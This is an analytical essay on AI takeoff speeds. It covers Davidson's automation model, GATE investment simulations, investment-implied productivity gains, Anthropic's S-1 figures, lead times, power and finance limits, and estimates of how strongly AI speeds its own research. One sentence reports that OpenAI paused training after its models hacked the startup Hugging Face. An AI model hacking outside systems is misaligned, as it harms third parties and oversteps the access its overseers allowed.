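Spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 support both cases, depending on the model. A 2025 analysis used these data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, based on how the firms' mix of the two changed as computing power got cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, the firms can readily replace one input with the other, and if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back research. Davidson's ρ of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.67.

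| What researchers need besides labour | Estimated elasticity | Standard error, allowing for poor data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | 0.68 |
| Experiments near the frontier of scale | −0.10 | 0.30 |

The first estimate would allow a software explosion on fixed chips if r is high enough. The second is indistinguishable from zero (the theory doesn't allow negative values), which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments. The analysis favours the second model, and the reasoning about scale is plausible.

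But the data can hardly settle the matter. Figures for research computing power were so scarce that the analysis applied one ratio of research to training computing power, reported for OpenAI in 2024, to every firm and year, which more or less assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The first estimate has a different weakness. Some firms got computing power through partnerships with investors, so they may have bought more chips because money was available, not because chips were a good substitute for staff. Both estimates also come from years in which people did almost all the research, and an elasticity measured then may not hold when AI labour increases a thousandfold.

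### Delays in making chips

AI can loosen the limit on experiments by designing better chips, but this takes longer to help because a factory must first make them.

Even so, the chip and software loops together need surprisingly little automation. AI could do only 70% of the work in chip design, which reduces Davidson's return of 5.2 to 3.6. If buyers spend the same amount on chips every year and the multiplication formula holds, the two loops sustain each other when

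f·(1.25 + 3.6) > 1,

or f > 0.21, far below the 0.8 for software alone.

An explosion is unlikely at f = 0.21, though, because cumulative hardware research grows at only 5% a year and each round of this loop has to wait for new chips. Just above the threshold, a freeze in human effort would slow software progress for several years before better chips made up for it. Loops through hardware can therefore become self-sustaining earlier than a software loop and still matter less for takeoff.

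Factories and equipment also limit the gains. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI without more equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise world output only about sixfold. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, also use a CES function, with separate physical and intelligence sectors. They argue that economists miss how fast AI can grow when they treat it as ordinary capital, while forecasters who apply AI's scaling laws to the whole economy miss how slowly physical capital and labour grow. This difference in growth rates probably matters more for chip production than for software research, which fits Davidson's later crossover for chips.

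### How long takeoff takes in the simulations

Davidson found no simple way to solve the whole model, so he simulated it. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff in the model lasts about five years, compared with 12 years from investment alone. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs. The median time from 20% to 100% automation is 2.9 years, and 80% of the results lie between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

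Automation accounts for the drop from 12 years to five, but not for the further drop to three. Davidson discarded inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This reduced the median gap in effective compute from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff from five years to about four. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work accounts for the remaining year.

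The simulations also show when the loops become important. The table gives median doubling times, which Davidson calculated separately for each quantity.

| Years before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Software efficiency | Computation per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
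| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

The rate of software progress hardly changes between ten and five years before full automation. It doubles over the next three years and then increases sixfold within one year. A forecaster watching only this rate would have about two years' notice. The figures for world output are too optimistic, as Davidson acknowledges, because the model assumes that firms use new AI without delay.

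An informal forecast from the 2021 debate over takeoff speeds predicts a smaller speedup in the first stage than the steady-growth formula does. In the forecast, efficiency doubles about once a year with human researchers alone and every six months when AI does most of the work, and growth becomes hyperbolic only after that. In the formula, software progress is already twice as fast as in World 1 at f = 0.25 and almost five times as fast at f = 0.5. The slower forecast is easier to reconcile with strong bottlenecks, under which AI can do most of the tasks and still add rather little.

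Davidson adjusts his final probabilities for some of what the model leaves out. He adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI capabilities might jump suddenly. He also lengthens takeoffs in general by about 30%, because developers need time to gather data, deploy new systems and move people to other tasks. His median remains about three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

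Research may also reach these thresholds before the rest of the economy does. In Davidson's example, AI already does 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of other tasks, the point at which he starts measuring takeoff. Under the steady-growth formula, the loop would then supply half of software growth. Software progress would still need growing budgets until AI did 80% of research tasks.

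## What decides how much is spent, and what caps it

Davidson's calculation takes budget growth as given, apart from the jump at wake-up. In practice, investors compare what they pay with what they expect to earn, so the returns on AI can govern spending long before AI does any research.

### Investment as a choice

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, investment depends on its future returns. The model has separate modules for AI development, automation and the wider economy.

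The development module turns money into effective compute. A dollar can buy chips, research on better chips or research on better algorithms. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, whereas better chip designs improve only newly bought chips. About 30% of the stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

Buying quickly is expensive. Let u be a year's purchases as a multiple of the existing stock, times an adjustment period in years. The average price per chip, relative to the normal price, is then

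((1+u)^χ − 1) / (χ·u).

GATE uses values of χ above 2. As an illustration, if χ is 3 and the adjustment period is one year, the price per chip is 2.3 times normal for a buyer who buys as many chips in a year as already exist, and 37 times normal for one who buys nine times as many.

The automation module uses Davidson's gap. The share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute in the largest training run. More computation per task can again replace some training, and in GATE's example 100 times more achieves as much as a training run ten times larger. Computing power that isn't used for training is used to run "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person.

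In the economic module, people and digital workers produce output together with ordinary capital. Tasks limit one another through a CES function with a default ρ of −0.65, a slightly stronger bottleneck than Davidson's −0.5. A hypothetical planner then divides output between consumption, the three kinds of AI investment and other capital, so as to maximise

∫ e^(−(β−n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt.

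Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth, β measures impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. The planner gives up consumption today whenever doing so brings enough extra consumption later. GATE has no competing firms, and in its basic version the planner knows from the start how much compute full automation will require.

In GATE, AI contributes to research only by increasing the output that pays for it. It does none of the research itself, so any acceleration comes from the feedback loop between output and investment.

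Returns may also rise with scale. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* treats output as proportional to U·T^c, where T is the computation spent on training a model, U is the computation spent on running it, and c is about 1. Twice as many chips can produce four times the output, because a developer can run twice as many copies of a model that is also twice as efficient. If AI could also manufacture chips and all output went into making more of them, growth would be hyperbolic even without research. The effect is limited because extra training can replace computation spent on running the model only over a few orders of magnitude, and because extra output lowers the price of that output. But it still gives investors a reason to pay for very large training runs before AI can help with research.

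### The default run and its corrections

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that under GATE's default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who helped develop GATE, consider that growth figure extremely unlikely.

The planner spends so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do most of their work. Ignoring running costs, spending $25 trillion would pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by six months. Fast growth then comes early because it doesn't require full automation. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI does 30% of tasks, although 30% growth requires AI to do 50% to 70% of them.

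Potlogea and Ho looked for forces that would make the results less extreme, and added three optional corrections.

One test accounts for the benefits of research that developers can't capture. Other firms learn from a developer's research without paying for it, so the developer does less research than would be best for everyone. In the test, the planner treats research spending as though only a tenth of it counted. Investment in 2025 barely changes, probably because this correction doesn't change the return on buying chips.

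Uncertainty matters more. Suppose the planner gives even odds to AI stalling at 30% of tasks and to AI reaching 100%. Combined with the research correction, this cuts investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%. The two possibilities look identical until AI passes 30%, so the planner has no reason to change the odds before then. Well-informed investors would hold back for years and then suddenly spend more, so Davidson's wake-up could happen even if nobody had been undervaluing AI.

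GATE normally assumes that workers move immediately from tasks AI has taken over to tasks it can't do. The remaining correction keeps them in their original tasks, which makes the unautomated tasks a tighter bottleneck. With half of all tasks automated and unlimited AI, the economy's total labour input can rise at most 5.8-fold under GATE's equations if workers move, but only 2.9-fold if they stay.

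With all three corrections, the economy still grows 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive near full automation. Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more bottlenecks would force the model to produce the result they wanted.

GATE takes its investment figure, 15% of world output, as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It also lists reasons why the model may be wrong, such as future regulation, taxes on AI profits and the cost of robots for physical tasks. But 15% of world output is about $16 trillion, some 40 times what the largest investors spent in 2025. A gap that large is better evidence that the model is wrong than that investors are spending too little. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions affect spending than for predicting how much people will spend.

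### Expected gains inferred from investment

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from actual spending and work out what firms must expect in return. In their model, the AI sector produces

output = z^(1−α) · K^α,

where z is productivity, K is capital and α is one third. The most profitable amount of capital is proportional to z. If firms try to own 2.7 times as much capital, they must believe that productivity has risen 2.7-fold.

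This is roughly what the data imply. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that equipment loses 25% of its value each year and that the 2022 spending only replaced these losses, so the firms owned $620 billion of capital. Actual and projected spending for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. After allowing for wear,

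productivity gain = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7.

The result depends only moderately on the forecast for 2027. If spending that year matches 2026, the gain is 2.4. The 2022 starting point matters more, because some of that year's spending went to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. If half of it was unrelated to AI, and that amount has stayed constant since, the gain is 4.4.

The calculation measures what managers believe, on the assumption that their investments at least break even. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, or a race in which each firm invests as if it will win most of the market. To test for a race, they repeat the calculation as though each firm expected to be the only survivor. The implied gains range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so a race alone doesn't explain the spending. The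 check doesn't rule out a bubble, since every firm could be too optimistic about the technology itself.

Investment data also can't separate gains that have already happened from gains firms expect later, so high investment is compatible with both growth models. A company might buy chips now for an AI it hopes to have in 2029. And z comes from outside the model, so it could rise because customers find AI useful or because AI has started to speed up research.

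Wachter and Wachter assume two chances of a further jump of the same size after 2027, each with a probability of 50%. If neither happens, AI adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, and if both do, it adds 58%. Without a further jump, firms only need to replace old equipment, so investment falls to about $441 billion a year, less than half their estimate for 2027. Even a real, permanent productivity gain therefore supports only a temporary surge in spending.

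### Spending and revenue in 2026

The table gives capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The 2026 figures are company forecasts as of June 2026, except for Microsoft's, which comes from analysts. No company had given formal guidance for 2027, so the figures for that year are Wachter and Wachter's estimates.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
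| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The total equals 1.2% of US GDP in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026, though some of the spending is abroad. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%.

The best figures for an AI laboratory come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion on that revenue. The loss is a misleading measure of the business because, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, $72.4 billion of it is a non-cash charge, which arose because convertible notes and similar securities gained value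 along with the company.

Operating results show more clearly how much of the work customers pay for. In the next table, total operating costs are revenue plus the operating loss, or minus the operating profit. The second-quarter figures come from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The 2026 figures are probably unaudited because they cover only part of the year, and companies normally have only their annual accounts audited before a listing.

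| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating costs ($ billion) | Costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 7% |
| 2024 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 11% |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 96% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 109% |

Anthropic left its run-rate revenue blank in its S-1 filing, but its second-quarter revenue annualizes to $46 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, and that its growth slowed in the third quarter.

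Anthropic's customers now pay for its current operations, including $8.9 billion of computing costs in the first half of the year. If outside investors had stopped adding money in mid-2026, the company could have continued at the same scale. This is a large change from what Cunningham and colleagues found, when laboratories relied mainly on outside investment.

Anthropic probably couldn't have kept growing as planned on its second-quarter revenue alone. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Kahawatungu counts $637 billion in named contracts. Even the lower figure is almost 14 years of revenue at the second-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue grows several times over or investors provide the difference.

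Anthropic also rents much of its computing power from companies that paid for the chips in advance. Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 15% on top of 25% depreciation, so $755 billion of new equipment has to earn about $300 billion in its first year, after running costs. Anthropic's entire revenue is less than a sixth of that. Other AI customers also bring in revenue, and some of the equipment isn't used for AI. But much of the money for the equipment comes from advertising, online shopping, older cloud services and borrowing. Anthropic's operations are close to self-sustaining by the test of whether inputs would keep growing without additional outside money, but the construction behind them is still investment-driven.

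### Erdil's speed constant with newer figures

These figures make it possible to update the constant k in *hyperbolic takeoff*, which Erdil estimated from 2021 data. With B at 0.5, his formula amounts to

k = (rise in annual revenue × √world output) / investment^1.5.

Potlogea and Ho's percentages imply world output of about $104 trillion. The closest investment counterpart to Erdil's broad total is the $381 billion of capital expenditure in 2025. If Anthropic's revenue stays at its second-quarter level for the rest of 2026, its revenue for the year will be about $39 billion, $35 billion more than in 2025.

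The main thing missing is the revenue of the rest of the industry. The table therefore shows the result for Anthropic alone and for an industry whose revenue is assumed, for illustration, to rise twice as much. The last column is based on the assumption that all of world output goes into improving AI, as in Erdil's 8-month calculation.

| Investment counted | Rise in annual revenue | k | Time from AGI to divergence |
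|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's figures for 2021, $100 billion | $10 billion | 3.2 | 7.6 months |
| Five firms in 2025, $381 billion | $35 billion (Anthropic alone) | 1.5 | 16 months |
| Five firms in 2025, $381 billion | $70 billion | 3.0 | 8 months |
| The same firms' spending above its 2022 level, $226 billion | $70 billion | 6.6 | 3.6 months |
| Anthropic's own costs in 2025, $12.6 billion | $35 billion (Anthropic alone) | 250 | 3 days |

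When calculated from broad totals, k stays within about a factor of two of Erdil's value, even though investment has almost quadrupled. The three-day result comes from a single successful company, Anthropic, which benefits from research and chips that others paid for, so its own costs understate the investment behind its revenue.

The agreement is only weak support for the model, because the 2021 investment figure covered money put into AI companies, while the 2025 figure covers buildings and equipment. The newer data also leave the exponent B uncertain. Investment rose 3.8-fold between 2021 and 2025. If the yearly rise in revenue grew sevenfold over that period, from $10 billion to $70 billion, B is about 0.45, close to Erdil's 0.5. If it grew only to $35 billion, B is slightly negative and the model would predict no explosion.

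### Shares of world output

The $755 billion forecast for 2026 is about 0.7% of world output. Davidson expects spending of "trillions of dollars a year" after wake-up, which would be about 2% of world output or more if it means at least $2 trillion. Spending would pass $2 trillion in 2029 if it kept growing at 44% a year, the rate implied by Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as expecting multiple trillions by 2028 or 2029.

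At the same growth rate, and with the world economy growing 3% a year, spending would not reach Erdil's practical limit of 10% to 20% of world output until between 2034 and 2036. Erdil based this limit on rising input prices, but GATE includes rising chip prices and its planner still spends 24%, because full automation is worth so much. So expensive inputs need not stop the spending, but they reduce how many chips each dollar buys.

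### Longer lead times

Epoch AI expects spending growth to slow well before it reaches such shares. Larger projects take longer to build, and investors want to see the return on one project before they pay for one ten times larger. The estimates below give the time from planning to use.

| What a laboratory has to do | Investment | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
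| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and that total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

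The five-year delay is hard to get from the rule. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would delay the cluster by only about two years. Epoch AI gets a longer delay by letting the lead times accumulate, which makes sense if every round has to wait for the results of the last. In its closing discussion, Epoch AI also uses eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says the true figure might be four months.

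Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although one to two years is more typical. Builders can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to speed up construction. Laboratories can keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by shifting computing power away from other uses.

Recent contracts give more reason to doubt that investors wait for results. Microsoft's commitments for leases that hadn't yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, and some of those leases start as late as 2031. Anthropic's commitments are many times its revenue. Companies seem to be ordering several rounds of expansion at once. This shortens the wait between rounds but makes a wrong forecast more expensive, and factories still take time to build.

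### Power and memory chips

Electricity is one of the slower inputs to expand. Wachter and Wachter's most modest scenario implies AI equipment that draws about 141 gigawatts, and their most extreme about 1,020. Large American power plants have typically supplied 0.1 to 1 gigawatt each and taken two to six years to build, so even the modest scenario would require the equivalent of at least 141 large plants. The 141-gigawatt figure is based on a cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt of AI capacity. At $40 billion, the highest estimate they cite, the same money would buy only 44 gigawatts.

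Epoch AI expects construction times near the low end, two to three years, because AI companies will pay to remove obstacles. They can also reopen closed plants, as at Three Mile Island. SpaceX aims to launch 100 gigawatts of computing capacity into orbit each year, with the first deployments as early as 2028. Power therefore looks more like a delay of several years than a fixed ceiling. GATE includes a fixed ceiling based on how much heat the Earth can shed, but it corresponds to several quadrillion of the chips that laboratories used in 2024.

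AI processors also need fast memory chips, which are made in separate factories. If those factories take as long to build as Epoch AI estimates for advanced processor factories, a memory shortage could last four or five years once existing plants are full. Upgrading existing plants might take about two years. Until then, extra money would mostly raise memory prices.

### Finance

Investors could also refuse to pay. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in AI shares, higher borrowing costs and growing doubts about whether data centres will earn back their cost quickly enough. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Even so, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from shareholders, and SpaceX had arranged $40 billion to lease chips and servers.

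In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI growth makes capital more expensive because future income becomes larger but less certain, and investors demand higher returns for bearing the risk. In their calculation for an economy that AI dominates, safe interest rates rise by about half a percentage point, and the extra return investors demand on shares rises by about three points.

A higher required return would slow investment less than one might expect, because chips lose value so fast. Desired capital in the model is proportional to (required return + depreciation)^(−1.5), and depreciation accounts for 25 of the 40 percentage points in that sum. Raising the required return by 3.5 points therefore cuts desired capital by only 12%. If firms instead came to believe that AI productivity had doubled rather than risen 2.7-fold, they would want 26% less capital. This makes disappointing products a bigger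 threat to AI spending than higher interest rates.

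## What the record of 2025 and 2026 shows

Financial data show who pays for AI research, but not how much of the research AI does or how much difference its work makes. The pace of AI progress may not show this either, because a weak feedback loop can produce the same growth curve as no loop at all.

### Why a smooth trend can't decide

Suppose that outside inputs to research (staff and purchased chips) triple every year, and that algorithmic efficiency also triples every year. Perhaps r is 1 and AI contributes nothing. Or perhaps r is only 0.6, but each 1% gain in efficiency raises research input by another 0.67%, because better AI does more of the work. If X is the outside input and m is that 0.67, the steady-growth formula for a partly automated laboratory becomes

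g(S) = r·g(X) / (1 − r·m).

Under both explanations, growth is 110% a year, continuously compounded, which is equivalent to tripling every year. Under the second explanation, the loop supplies 40% of that growth.

Even a freeze on outside inputs wouldn't tell these two cases apart. After t years, growth in both would be

g(S) / (1 + g(X)·t),

or 52% after one year and 34% after two. The loop softens the slowdown. But with a lower r, cumulative research must have been growing faster before the freeze, so it has further to fall, and the two effects cancel. Progress would hold up through a freeze only if r·m had reached 1, or if AI kept taking over new tasks while outside inputs stood still.

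Better evidence of a weaker loop would be an acceleration that purchased inputs can't explain. A loop that is getting stronger should produce one, but unusually good ideas from people could too, so this evidence isn't conclusive either. Researchers can also try to measure AI's contribution directly.

The pauses of 2026 can't show whether the feedback loop would keep going without new money, because a pause in training interrupts the loop itself. For example, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the startup Hugging Face.

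### Capability trends and purchased inputs

Epoch AI compares models over time with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues. It estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. METR instead tracks the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts its recent doubling time at 3.5 months.

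The two measures agree quite well. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, quotes a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14.5 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

Neither measure is ideal. METR's tasks are mostly coding tasks, which laboratories work especially hard to automate. METR also considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models of 2026 have reached that limit, so the horizon can no longer show whether progress is speeding up.

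According to *METR Time Horizons*, both measures began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. This is the clearest acceleration in the public data, and it came too early for AI research labour to have caused much of it. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, a year later, and Cunningham and colleagues note that even then studies hadn't conclusively shown that AI helped engineers at all.

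Converting index points into computation lets us check whether later progress has grown faster than its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when training computation grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. The index has been rising by about that much each year, as if effective compute were growing tenfold a year.

| Input | Growth per year |
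|---|---|
| Computation for training notable models, since 2010 | 4- to 5-fold |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | 3.3-fold |
| Staff at leading laboratories, 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold |

If training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, they account for 9 to 10.5 of the 14.5 points. That leaves 4 to 5.5 points for better algorithms, or roughly a twofold improvement a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a threefold improvement from earlier data. Research inputs have also been growing by a factor of two to three.

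So the public index provides no evidence that progress has been faster than laboratories' spending would explain. Larger training runs alone would produce about two thirds of its growth. The main weakness of this calculation is that laboratories have disclosed little about training computation since 2024. If training computation grew only threefold a year, algorithms must have improved about threefold a year too, which would still be an ordinary rate.

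### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

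Anthropic put 26% of its work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The automated share f counts tasks that AI performs in place of people. An AL4 task still needs a supervisor, so the 26% is not a measure of f and shouldn't be compared directly with Davidson's crossover of 0.25 for software research. The data are consistent with two very different values of f. On a strict reading, f is zero because nothing has reached AL5. If AI instead supplies half the value of all the work at AL3 and AL4, f is about 0.45.

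The index may also include work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose people used to do 100 tasks, and AI agents now add 35 experiments or code checks that weren't worth a person's time. AI then leads 26% of all tasks without taking over any of the original 100. The extra work may be useful, but unlike automation in Davidson's model, it doesn't free researchers for other tasks.

Another difficulty is that the models weight tasks by value, whereas Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records. A month of routine debugging probably leaves more records than one good idea about what to try next.

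Counts of agents and chips have similar problems. More than 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, but that figure doesn't measure how much each one achieved. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models that write code for its staff (internal coding inference) had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less.

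### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves by one index point, an approach that does not use f. Multiplying this quantity by the return to research and by the response of capability to better algorithms gives the strength of the loop. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last term, assuming that better algorithms raise capability as much as more computation does. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, which means that each index point must add more than about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research more than about 15% more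 productive.

To estimate the actual value, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no benefit at that time. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, even though they think the survey answers are probably far too high. The survey appeared with the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, which adds some error.

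#### What counts as a productivity gain

The 9% figure also depends on research effort rising as much as staff productivity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the real increase is smaller, because research also needs computing power. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort is the product of its inputs, with labor raised to the power of one third, quadrupling staff productivity raises research effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

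The table shows how this affects the strength of the loop. The lower gains come from METR's survey of technical workers, who reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

| Gain in staff productivity over 16 points | Loop strength if all research speeds up equally | Loop strength if staff are a third of research |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.05 |

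All these values are well below 1, but they depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as the fastest estimate implies, the return to research is 2.1 and the highest value in the table rises to 1.2, which would reverse the paper's conclusion. However, a tenfold improvement on top of four- to fivefold growth in training runs should have raised the index by 24 or 25 points a year. At the twofold rate that the index implies, the highest value falls to about 0.4.

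Another problem is that 9% is an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the current return. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came from the last four points, the return over those points was about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. They say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

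They also suggest estimating the middle term from spending. If laboratories choose their inputs well, the response of research to capability equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by 0.15 to 0.3. This multiplier measures how much a more capable AI is worth relative to more copies of the existing one. Passing the 15% threshold would then require that share to be at least half. No laboratory has published its share.

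In their note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

#### Adding revenue to the calculation

The 15% threshold covers only the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues also derive a condition for a model in which AI revenue pays for further inputs. The total strength is the sum of the contributions from the research loop, revenue spent on training computation and data, and revenue spent on computing power for research. They haven't calibrated this condition, but some of their figures allow a rough calibration.

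Laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which is 7.6% per index point. If better AI causes all of this growth and laboratories' purchases of computing power rise in proportion to revenue, the training channel has a strength of 0.076 × 6.5, or 0.49, leaving data aside. If computing power also makes up two thirds of research inputs, the research channel adds 0.33. The research loop adds another 0.19, which brings the total to almost exactly 1.

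This figure is probably too high. Revenue also grows because more people learn to use existing models, and laboratories take some revenue from each other. Chips cost more and take longer to arrive if every laboratory orders them at once. But a weak research loop doesn't rule out returns-driven growth, because the commercial loop may contribute several times as much.

### Diminishing returns to AI researchers

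METR has also directly tested how much research AI agents can do, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail.

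Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. They found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that performance roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The returns to human labour fell much more slowly.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that can pick only the low apples. Few low apples remain in an optimisation problem that people have worked on for years. A new problem has many, so agents may contribute more to ordinary laboratory work than the speedrun suggests. But once the agents have found the easy improvements, buying more agent time won't help much.

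A growth spurt can also end because AI speeds up only part of the work. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Progress then slows to the rate at which people improve the other one.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which better algorithms help only in larger training runs:

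capability = min(A, T) · T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. If T stops growing, capability can't rise above T², however good the AI researchers are. The paper's own counterargument is that researchers may have found methods suited to ever-larger runs because their budgets kept growing. With a fixed supply of chips, people or AI might look for different methods. Nobody has tested this at the frontier.

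Finally, AI may get better at research on algorithms without improving much at other work, because optimising code is easy to check automatically, while judging a business plan or learning a new job is not. The research loop could then accelerate while the wider economy hardly changed. The commercial loop would stay weak, since customers mostly pay for other kinds of work.

### More code, but how much more progress?

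The productivity gains claimed for AI get smaller as the measure gets closer to the final result. Lines of merged code per Anthropic engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Staff reported a fourfold gain in their productivity. With labour at a third of research inputs, that fourfold gain becomes a 1.6-fold gain in research effort.

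Surveys of this kind deserve some suspicion. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 study, Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't make people better at estimating the gain.

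Firms in the wider economy report even smaller effects. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

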